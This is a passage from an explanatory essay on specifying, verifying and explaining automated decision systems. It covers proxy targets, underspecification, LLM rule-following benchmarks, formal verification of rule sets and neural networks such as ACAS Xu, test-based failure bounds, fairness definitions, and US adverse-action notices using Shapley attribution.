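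The bias came from the target, and changing the target reduced it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was modestly worse at predicting cost, with its top group accounting for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

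Human review had a much smaller effect. Doctors made the final decisions for most candidates, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

A rules engine can have this kind of fault too. Robodebt's formula used average income as a stand-in for what people earned each fortnight. Critics who read the method could see the stand-in because it was in the line that produced the debts, whereas the health algorithm's manufacturer chose its stand-in before fitting began.

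### Models that pass the same test

Even a good target does not determine a single model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning cases of the same kind that were not used in training. The model a developer gets may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a network's starting weights.

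One of their experiments used a model to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained the model 15 times, using five random seeds for each of three network types. All 15 versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that rises when a model catches more true cases with fewer false alarms, so a hospital applying the usual acceptance test could have picked any of them.

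The researchers then moved each patient's records in the test data to a different time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Hospital staff usually measure creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in a routine morning panel, and take extra samples from patients who need closer monitoring. The timing and number of tests therefore reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill the patient is. If the model had learned mainly about kidneys, its predictions should have changed little.

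Performance fell, and the 15 models spread further apart. Two models that differed only in their random seed reversed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. A hospital with a different laboratory timetable could have had quite different results from each model, and could not have foreseen this from the original scores. The experiment doesn't show how much harm this would do in practice, since the changes were artificial and kidney function varies somewhat through the day.

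A physician could have written down the requirement "Do not rely on the time of day" in a minute. Meeting it apparently would not have hurt performance, because a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. But nobody had included it in the target, the data, the loss or the acceptance test, so whether the model met it depended partly on the random seed.

Simple models can also be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data, each using a different selection of variants from groups of near-duplicates. The models performed similarly on British participants, but their performance varied much more on a "non-British" group. Credit data contain near-duplicates too, such as several measures of card use. A reviewer of a scorecard can at least see which measure the bank picked and ask why. With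 a large network, the reviewer has to guess what the model might be relying on and design a test for it.

Rule writers face a version of this problem, since two teams working from the same policy would probably write different rules. But their managers could compare the two rule sets and argue about the lines that differ.

### A policy in prose

With a language model, the bank has a written policy again, and an overseer can dispute a sentence in it as easily as a row in a table. But the model's weights determine how it applies that sentence, so someone has to measure how closely its decisions follow the text. Most published measurements use rules exact enough to have one right answer, such as those for tax forms and baggage fees.

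*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, gave models the full text of 95 real rules and 816 problems about airline fees, basketball transfers and income tax. Under one airline rule, a bag that is both too heavy and too large incurs only the higher of the two surcharges. A model added a $200 weight surcharge to a $30 size surcharge and charged $230 instead of $200. The rules that models missed most often were largely ones that apply only under certain conditions.

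On the hardest tax problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the test, correctly applied 91% of the rules it used but got only 19% of the final answers right without a worked example. Small errors that compound would produce roughly this gap. If a return needs 20 rules and each has an independent 91% chance of being applied correctly, all 20 will be correct about 15% of the time.

Those models are long out of date. For current ones, a good source is a harder-edged test from the tax software company Column Tax. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gives a model a taxpayer's details and counts the return as correct only if every evaluated line matches the output of a conventional tax engine, which by construction scores 100%. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, ran its cases on much newer models in October 2026:

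| Model | Returns exactly right | Exactly right with web search | Lines right with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 89.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 84.4% |

The gain from web search suggests that some of the errors came from missing information rather than misapplied rules. Some were also tiny, since GPT-6 with web search got 78% of returns right within $5 on every line, but about one return in five was off by more than that. GPT-6 did far better when it wrote a tax program to do the calculating. On a different set of 193 private tax questions, Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first with 77.64%, but that figure is an average of partial marks awarded by another language model.

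Models still seem to handle exceptions poorly. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested models on sets of 200 rules, and scores were consistently low where an exception determined whether a rule applied. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so the scores may understate what the models can do. This weakness is worrying because policies often use exceptions to protect people in unusual circumstances.

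A low score can result from errors in the benchmark rather than the model. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks of this kind and found errors in the answer keys and the scoring. On one tax form in RuleArena, the filer must subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the reference answers did not replace negative results with zero. In one case it calculated a refund of $387 for a taxpayer who owed $703, so a model that followed the form would have been marked wrong. Correcting the program changed 27 of the 300 tax answers. In another benchmark, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Fixing this raised the acceptance rates of three models by more than 80 percentage points each.

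To test whether a language model follows a prose policy, someone must first work out what the policy requires in each test case. RuleArena did this for airline fees and tax by writing the rules as a program. A bank that tests its language model this way has brought back a small rules engine as the standard of correctness, and that engine needs checking too.

Comparing final answers can also hide faults. Xiao and Cai describe a reference program from *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark based on statutes and other rules. The program calculates exemptions for a taxpayer who supports her father. She should get a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for him. The program counted the father twice and left her out, but still reached the correct total of $4,000. Anyone who reads the program can find the mistake, but they would have no equivalent text to check if a language model made the same one.

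Some cases have no right answer to compare with. In PolicyGuardBench, a test of whether a sequence of actions violates a policy, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical cases with opposite answers. They could not say which answers were correct, because the contradictions might come from careless labelling or from details missing in the case summaries. The bank's prose policy creates the same difficulty by allowing for a "convincing explanation" of missed payments. No answer key can settle which explanations are convincing, but the model will still produce a decision for every letter.

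### Rules, standards and judgement

Perhaps "convincing" belongs in the policy anyway. Legal scholars have long argued over whether exact rules get their clarity by leaving out things that matter. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content in advance, while a court gives a standard its content after people have acted, by deciding whether the speed was excessive.

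Rules can produce both wrong refusals and wrong approvals. Row A of the bank's table refuses someone whose only missed payment fell during a hospital stay, but who may be a good risk. Row C approves someone with three missed payments whose cards are at 79% of their limits. A loan officer told to approve people who are likely to repay could get both cases right. On this view, a rules engine is legible partly because it ignores hard cases, and a less legible system that handles them well may serve the policy's purpose better.

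Much of this is right, but it confuses exactness with crudeness. Kaplow treats the level of detail as separate from timing, so a rule can be as fine-grained as its writers are willing to make it. The bank could add a row for missed payments during a hospital stay. But such rows take work to write and maintain, as Digital's engineers knew well, and nobody can list every good excuse in advance.

Some policies need judgement, but a learned model is not necessarily a good way to supply it. When a court applies a standard, it hears the person concerned, gives reasons, and often guides later cases. Boosted trees do none of this. Training fixes their behaviour before the applicant applies, as with a rule, but the applicant cannot look it up. A language model comes closer, since it can read a letter about a hospital stay and write a reply. Yet its decision on one letter does not bind its decision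 on the next, and nobody at the bank has decided what counts as "convincing".

The bank can also leave some decisions to human judgement. Row B of its table already sends applicants with many recent inquiries to a loan officer, and the bank could do the same for anyone who blames a missed payment on illness. Loan officers are slower than software and don't always agree with each other, but an overseer can see which cases go to them, dispute the bank's choice of those cases, and ask the officer to justify the decision.

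## Verification and testing before use and after each change

Once a bank has a specification, someone has to check whether the system meets it, and check again after every change. For written rules, a program can do much of this by going through the possible combinations of facts. People can also prove properties of learned models, but only properties they can state exactly, and mostly for small models. An overseer has to rely on tests for nearly everything a language model does.

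### Checking a set of rules

Suppose the bank replaces its decision table with three new rules:

1. If the history is under three years and utilisation is above 80%, refuse.
2. If there was no missed payment in the past year, approve.
3. If the history is three years or longer and there was a missed payment, refer the case to a loan officer.

Each rule sounds reasonable by itself. Three yes-or-no conditions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so a checker can simply write them all out:

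| History | Utilisation | Missed payment | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | high | yes | 1 | refuse |
| short | high | no | 1 and 2 | **conflict** |
| short | low | yes | none | **gap** |
| short | low | no | 2 | approve |
| long | high | yes | 3 | refer |
| long | high | no | 2 | approve |
| long | low | yes | 3 | refer |
| long | low | no | 2 | approve |

Take two applicants, each with a one-year credit history. The one with credit cards at their limits and a clean record gets both a refusal and an approval, while the one with low card balances and one missed payment gets neither.

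*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. The program grouped rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one chemotherapy. For each group, it listed every combination of conditions and the rules that applied. It flagged conflicts and gaps, as well as redundant rules, which give the same result in the same situation, and rules that repeated another rule with an extra condition.

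One group of seven rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan. The rules depended on three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation. Of the eight possible combinations, one had a conflict, one had a redundant pair, and two had no rule. The conflict affected patients with poor blood counts who were in their first cycle since radiation but not their first cycle of chemotherapy. Rule 69 lowered their dose because of the blood counts, and rule 600 did not. The two combinations with no rule also involved poor blood counts.

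Some findings were false alarms. One rule appeared to conflict with others in the group, but it was a default that ran only if all the normal rules failed. Other findings can involve impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. A redundant pair may do no harm until someone edits one of the two rules and forgets the other. The program therefore displayed possible errors for an expert to judge.

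The checker ran while the team was still building ONCOCIN. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the article, reports that the checker found rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies it found came from rules filed under the wrong context. The specialists found its tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program at Lockheed that also checked for unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules.

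A clean result means the rules are complete and do not contradict each other, but they can still be wrong. If someone had typed 520 milligrams instead of 250, the checker would not have caught the error. Robodebt's formula would also have passed, because it gave exactly one answer for every income.

### Tables too long to write out

Thirty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations. A solver avoids listing them by searching for a single case that would reveal a fault. To find a gap in the bank's three rules, it looks for an applicant to whom none of them applies:

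- Rule 2 must not apply, so the applicant has a missed payment.
- Given the missed payment, rule 3 fails to apply only if the history is short.
- Given the short history, rule 1 fails to apply only if utilisation is 80% or less.

That is the gap from the table, and the solver found it in three forced steps without checking the other seven combinations. When no step is forced, the solver tries a value, follows the consequences, and backs up if it reaches a contradiction. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the search has proved that the rules have no gap. To find a conflict between two rules, the solver looks for an applicant who meets the conditions of both.

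The search can still take a very long time in the worst case. In practice, solvers can often handle large rule sets because a few choices determine most of the remaining conditions.

### What can be proved about a learned model

The same approach works for some learned models. In the loan example, the total for the three boosted trees starts at −9, and the bank refuses anyone whose total is above −3. A reviewer can show without running any cases that the model never refuses an applicant with a history of three years or more. For these applicants, Tree 1 adds 0, Tree 2 adds at most 3, and Tree 3 adds at most 2.5, so the total cannot exceed −3.5.

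Two other properties are useful to a lender: monotonicity and a bound on change. A model is monotone in an input if raising that input can only push the output one way. These trees are monotone in delinquencies, because only Tree 2 uses them and its output rises from 0 to 3. A bound on change limits how far the output can move when one input changes. Only Tree 1 tests utilisation, so a change in card balances alone can shift the total by at most 4.

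Adding up the largest leaves can wrongly suggest that a refusal is possible. Suppose a fourth tree adds 2.5 when utilisation is below 30%, and the bank wants to know whether the model could refuse someone with no missed payments and few inquiries. The largest leaves give −9 + 4 + 2.5 = −2.5, which would be a refusal. But no applicant can get both the 4 and the 2.5, since the first requires utilisation above 80% and the second requires it below 30%. A verifier avoids this error by splitting utilisation into ranges and checking each one. Above 80% the total is at most −5, below 30% it is at most −6.5, and in between it is −9, so the model approves in every case. With hundreds of trees that test the same few features at slightly different cut-offs, the number of splits can grow very quickly.

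Neural networks need the same two steps. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. A toy network from *Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), has one input *x* and two such units. One unit receives *x*, the other receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs:

$$\text{output} = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

Suppose a verifier checks whether the output stays at or below 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. It first bounds one layer at a time and calculates that each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. It then splits the problem by the sign of *x*. If *x* is positive, the second unit gives 0 and the output is *x*. If *x* is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the output is −*x*. Neither can exceed 1, so the property holds.

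Each unit may need a split, and 300 units have 2^300 combinations of on and off. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every network. The reason is that such networks can encode logic puzzles. In a puzzle whose variables are 0 or 1, the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*" becomes the unit

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big),$$

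which gives 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Add up one unit per clause, use some more units to rule out values between 0 and 1, and the sum can reach 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind, and nobody has found a way to do that.

The result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier. The Reluplex program split a unit only after trying five times to repair its values. After it split about 10% of the units, the bounds often settled the rest.

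### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers considered replacing an exact table with learned models. The system takes seven inputs describing an encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and its own previous advice. It gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

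An optimisation program filled in the table by calculating the expected cost of each advisory in nearly 90 million situations, for each of the five possible previous advisories. In flight, the system looks up the nearest situation and picks the advisory with the lowest cost. The table is too large to read in full, but anyone can look up an entry and see exactly what the aircraft would do.

The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which was too much for existing aircraft hardware. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training small neural networks to imitate the table and reports that they performed as well as it did in simulation. The version Katz and colleagues examined had 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each and needed less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues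 considered this insufficient for the networks because their inputs can take any value in a continuous range, and a fault could lie between the tested points.

They tried to prove ten properties instead. The main results were these:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower | "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold (low is good) | 45 | proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
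| Similar | "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | proved |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | strong right | 1 | proved |
| Large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | no answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | violated |

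According to Katz and colleagues, the 35 violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. People looked at the counterexamples and decided that the property was wrong rather than the networks. The violation in the last row took about 11 hours to find. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the original lookup table has the required property, so the network probably introduced the fault.

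Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the table, situation by situation. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the situations where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. This may be consistent with the good simulation results, since a weak left turn may avoid a collision as well as a strong one. But it shows how an average can hide disagreement in the situations that matter most. None of the ten properties required the networks to match the table.

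Boniol and colleagues saved space another way, by converting the tables into binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees that store identical branches only once. For each previous advisory, a table of 944 megabytes became a diagram of 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes that gives the same advice in every listed situation. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the costs, which the full system needs when several aircraft are nearby. The researchers used the diagrams to run ONCOCIN's kind of check on nearly 90 million situations and confirmed that each one has exactly one advisory.

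The diagrams are not readable either, because they come to about 1.5 million lines of code when written as a program. A system can therefore be exact and fully checkable even if nobody can read it. Such a system may serve an overseer who mainly wants proofs better than a few thousand readable rules that nobody has checked.

The diagrams also unexpectedly showed that four of the ten properties failed for at least one of the original tables. For two of the four, the comparison with the networks is loose because Katz and colleagues had stated them in terms of scores, which the diagrams omit. Even so, Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the list of properties should count as the correct account of the system. The people who proposed the properties presumably thought they described what the table did, but had no easy way to check.

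### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove the first property in the table above for 41 networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that included 186 checks of the ACAS Xu networks, each with a time limit of just under two minutes. Three programs settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

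The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, the largest being an image classifier. Most properties concerned robustness, for example that no change to an image within a small range can change its label. Others set limits on a network's output or required it to be monotone.

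The 94% is somewhat flattering because almost a third of the problems involved tiny networks that classify sentences, and the winner solved all of those. In a set of 60 problems chosen to include hard ones, it solved 63%. Size alone does not determine difficulty. The winner proved all 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter network, though some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. It proved 123 of 200 for two vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters each. Transformers are the type of network behind large language models.

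Another program reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The organisers of that test had removed cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would have been hard to detect. One program that came fourth overall gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would matter a good deal to an auditor who has to trust the result.

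Perhaps the most informative result for a lender came from a smaller track, where the verifiers found counterexamples in all 50 monotonicity checks on ACAS Xu networks. Ordinary training does not make a network monotone, though a developer can build in the constraint from the start.

The sentence classifiers show how far verification was from covering language models. A language model turned each sentence into numbers, and a small network sorted those numbers into two classes. The verifiers examined only the small network. For each sentence, the researchers drew a box around the numbers for several rewordings and required the network to give every point in the box the same label. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found a violation in 662. A violation may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and a proof does not cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box.

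### Fairness has no agreed formula

A verifier needs the property as a formula, and "treats applicants fairly" has several competing ones. Suppose that 90% of applicants in group A would repay a loan and 80% in group B. One definition requires equal approval rates. Another requires the model to be equally accurate for both groups, approving the same share *T* of the people who would repay and the same share *F* of those who would default. If *b* is the share of a group that would repay, then

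$$\text{approval rate} = F + b\,(T - F).$$

When *T* and *F* are the same for both groups, their approval rates differ by 0.1 × (*T* − *F*). The approval rates can be equal only if *T* equals *F*, meaning the model approves future defaulters at the same rate as everyone else. A useful model therefore can't satisfy both definitions here, and a verifier can't decide which one the bank should adopt.

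A third definition is easy to verify. It requires that changing only the applicant's group never changes the decision. Any model that doesn't receive the group as an input satisfies this automatically, including the biased health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

Some verifiers can now check particular fairness formulas, and a bank could use one after choosing a definition of fairness. But approval rates depend on who applies as well as on the model. A proof that covers every possible applicant doesn't establish how many of each kind will apply, so to check approval rates the bank also needs data or assumptions about the population.

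Written rules don't solve this problem either, since no table of combinations has a column for fairness.

### How much a clean test shows

Language models are far larger than the networks in the competition, and their inputs are harder to define. A bank can specify the range of possible utilisation, but not every letter that might explain a missed payment. The required behaviour is often described in prose as well. So the bank collects cases, decides the right answer to each, and tests the model on them.

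Suppose the model handles all *n* cases correctly. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean cases, the failure rate could still be about 1%. After 1,000, it could be 0.3%, which would mean 600 wrong decisions a year at a bank with 200,000 applications. Getting the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean cases. A single failure in *n* cases raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Even if all 1.5 million simulated encounters for ACAS Xu had gone well, they would only have shown a failure rate below about one in 500,000 encounters.

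The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. If only ten of the 1,000 test applicants wrote about a stay in hospital, the bound for people like them is about 26%, even if the model made no errors in the whole test. A thousand rewordings of twenty basic cases do not count as a thousand independent tests. A language model may also answer differently when a case is repeated, so one correct answer does not show that it will always get that case right.

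Rules engines need testing too, because someone may have miscoded a rule, as in Arkansas, or a data feed may deliver the wrong number. Suwa and colleagues warned that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee a faultless set of rules, so they wrote a program to examine the rules directly. A language model has nothing comparable to examine.

### After a change

According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's designers meant each rule to be a separate piece of knowledge that people could modify independently. Rules in large sets were less independent than this, and at Digital about half the rules changed every year. But a program can still determine an edit's effects by searching for every case in which the old and new rules give different answers.

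When the marketing department had the threshold for a "strained" file lowered from 80% to 60%, the text of the refusal rule stayed the same, but comparing decisions before and after the change would have exposed the problem immediately. The change affected only applicants with a history under three years, utilisation above 60% and up to 80%, and at least one missed payment in the past year. The bank had previously approved these applicants or, if they had many inquiries, referred them to a loan officer, but it would now refuse them all. ONCOCIN's checker similarly needed to re-examine only the groups of rules that a change affected.

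Retraining the model can change anyone's score, because each boosted tree builds on the ones before it. If a few thousand new loans change an early split, every later tree can change too.

The usual accuracy figures don't show how many decisions have changed. If the old and new models are each wrong about 5% of applicants, they may disagree about nobody or about as many as 10%. At a bank with 200,000 applications a year, up to 20,000 people could get a different answer while the reported accuracy stayed the same. The ACAS Xu comparison measured the effect of a larger change, replacing a table with networks. The networks' advice differed from the table's in 30% to 43% of the situations that called for a turn and in about 1% to 8% of the rest.

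A bank can limit the uncertainty by running both versions on the same recent applications and having staff review every decision that changed. This shows who gains and who loses, but only within the sample. For small networks, a developer may also be able to use a verifier to prove that the new version never differs from the old one by more than a set amount, since the competition's new format for writing properties can describe two networks at once.

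With a language model, a change may be a reworded sentence in the policy or an update from the supplier, and either could affect any case. The bank can rerun its old test cases if the right answers haven't changed. But if staff reworded the policy until the model passed those cases, the passes are no longer independent evidence, and the 3/*n* bound does not apply to them. The bank then needs new cases with answers from an expert. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 cases with no errors, which would take an expert 500 hours at ten minutes per case.

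## Explaining a refused loan

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. According to Shanklin and colleagues, legislators expected lenders who had to explain themselves to discriminate less. They also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so that they could improve their record or correct mistakes in it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives examples of such reasons, including a recent change of job and a short time living in the area.

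Both aims depend on the bank giving its real reasons. If it refuses someone because of their postcode but cites their card balances, it may be hiding discrimination, and the applicant will try to fix the wrong thing.

### What the notice must contain

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if it would puzzle the applicant. The commentary's example is the age of a car.

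The duty is otherwise quite light. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Many lenders use a standard checklist. Appendix C of the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, warns that ticking the closest item is not enough if the lender used a different factor.

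A lender that uses a rules engine can meet this duty with almost no effort. If a rule calls for automatic refusal, the lender must disclose the specific factor that triggered it. The applicant in the loan example failed row A of the decision table, so the notice should list a short credit history, high card use and a missed payment. It should not list the six inquiries, because row A applies regardless of how many there are.

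### Subtracting points

On a scorecard, every characteristic contributes to the total, so the bank has to work out which ones mattered most. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points for each characteristic with an average, either among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or among all applicants. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. The applicant in the example scored 20 points against a pass mark of 90. With invented averages, the calculation looks like this:

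| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of history | 10 | 25 | 15 | 27 | 17 |
| Utilisation | 5 | 22 | 17 | 20 | 15 |
| Delinquencies | 0 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| Inquiries | 5 | 18 | 13 | 19 | 14 |

If the bank lists two reasons, the first method gives the missed payment and utilisation, while the second gives the missed payment and the short history. The regulation allows either. So even a fully legible model doesn't have a single correct list of reasons, because the list depends on the comparison group. But anyone with the scorecard and the averages can check the bank's subtraction in a minute.

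### Shapley attribution

The boosted trees have no table of points to subtract. In the three-tree example, high utilisation adds 4 only if the history is short, so it has no fixed contribution. Lenders instead use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. The usual method is Shapley attribution, which comes from game theory and divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players.

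The method needs a reference, such as an approved borrower with a fifteen-year history, 30% utilisation, no missed payments and one inquiry. The trees give this borrower a total of −9 and the refused applicant 0.5, so there is a gap of 9.5 to divide among four factors. The calculation has three steps:

1. Start with the reference borrower and change one factor at a time to the applicant's value, recording how much each change raises the total.
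2. Repeat this for every possible order of the four factors. There are 24.
3. Average the recorded changes for each factor.

The order matters only for history and utilisation:

| Order | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History changes before utilisation (12 orders) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Utilisation changes before history (12 orders) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

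The averages sum to 9.5, so the method has divided the whole gap. In general, for *m* factors, let *s*(*S*) be the model's total when the factors in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The share of factor *j* is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[s(S \cup \{j\}) - s(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change from adding factor *j* to the set *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *j*. For history, the bracket is 4 whenever *S* includes utilisation and 0 otherwise. The fractions for the sets that include utilisation sum to one half, so the total for history is 4 × ½ = 2.

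Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing reasons this way, and the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. Shanklin and colleagues use the values 4, 3 and 2.5 to show what can go wrong. A notice with two reasons would list the missed payment and the inquiries, because they have the largest shares. But correcting either the short history or the high utilisation would lower the total by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

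The cut-off in the loan example is −3. Without the missed payment, the applicant's total would be −2.5, and without the excess inquiries it would be −2, so the bank would still refuse in either case. With lower utilisation, the total would be −3.5 and the bank would approve. If the 85% utilisation were a clerical error in the credit file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

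A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem here because the example has only four factors, but a real model may have hundreds. The bank could instead rank factors by how much the total would fall if each one changed alone, though this can overlook factors that raised the total. Suppose the model adds a penalty if an applicant has either a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and someone has both. Removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. Shapley attribution would assign half the penalty to each.

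The bank could also name the combination of factors, but applicants might misread it. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage is large. An applicant who is told this might rush to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

### Which explanation is more faithful?

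A bank might hope to settle the choice by measuring which explanation is more faithful to the model. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. All three start from the model's score for the case and change some of the factors to reference values:

- Infidelity checks whether the numbers that an explanation assigns to the factors correctly predict how the score changes. In the example below, one factor changes at a time, and the measure is the average squared error.
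- Sufficiency keeps only the factors the explanation names and measures how much of the score disappears. If little disappears, those factors are enough to produce the result.
- Comprehensiveness removes the factors the explanation names and measures how far the score falls. If it falls a long way, the result depended on them.

Their example is a model with four yes-or-no factors and a score of 20. Removing one factor lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the factor. Three explanations each assign numbers to the factors and name the two with the highest:

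| Factors named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of every single change, but the two factors it includes produce a score of only 1 by themselves.

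This conflict could not happen with a scorecard if all three measures used the same reference values. A scorecard adds up points for each factor, so the factors with the largest shortfalls are the best choice on every measure. The conflict comes from interactions between factors, which are also the reason a lender might prefer boosted trees. A learned model that sums a separate effect for each factor would avoid the conflict.

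Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures test different claims. "Utilisation was a principal reason" could mean that utilisation was enough to cause the refusal, that the refusal depended on it, or that it accounts for a large share of the gap. Faithfulness requires the notice's claim to be true, but which claim the notice makes depends on its purpose.

The law partly settles which reference profile to compare a refused applicant with. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the pass mark, because a notice explains why the bank refused someone instead of approving them, and because one of the commentary's two methods uses people who barely passed. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration used a much stronger profile, set at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor. The law does not settle how to treat factors that matter only together. Dividing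 their effect among them avoids counting it twice, but naming whatever would change the decision better serves the aim of helping applicants find errors.

A lender that can choose between several defensible methods can abuse that choice by picking the one that gives the least awkward reasons for a refusal. An auditor should therefore ask which reference and method the lender uses, and whether it chose them before it saw the results.

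### Testing the tools on refused applicants

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers from Stanford ran the best public test of commercial explanation tools several years ago. They trained four models on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). Two were simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The other two, a set of boosted trees and a large neural network, used hundreds of features. The boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.820 for the logistic regression.

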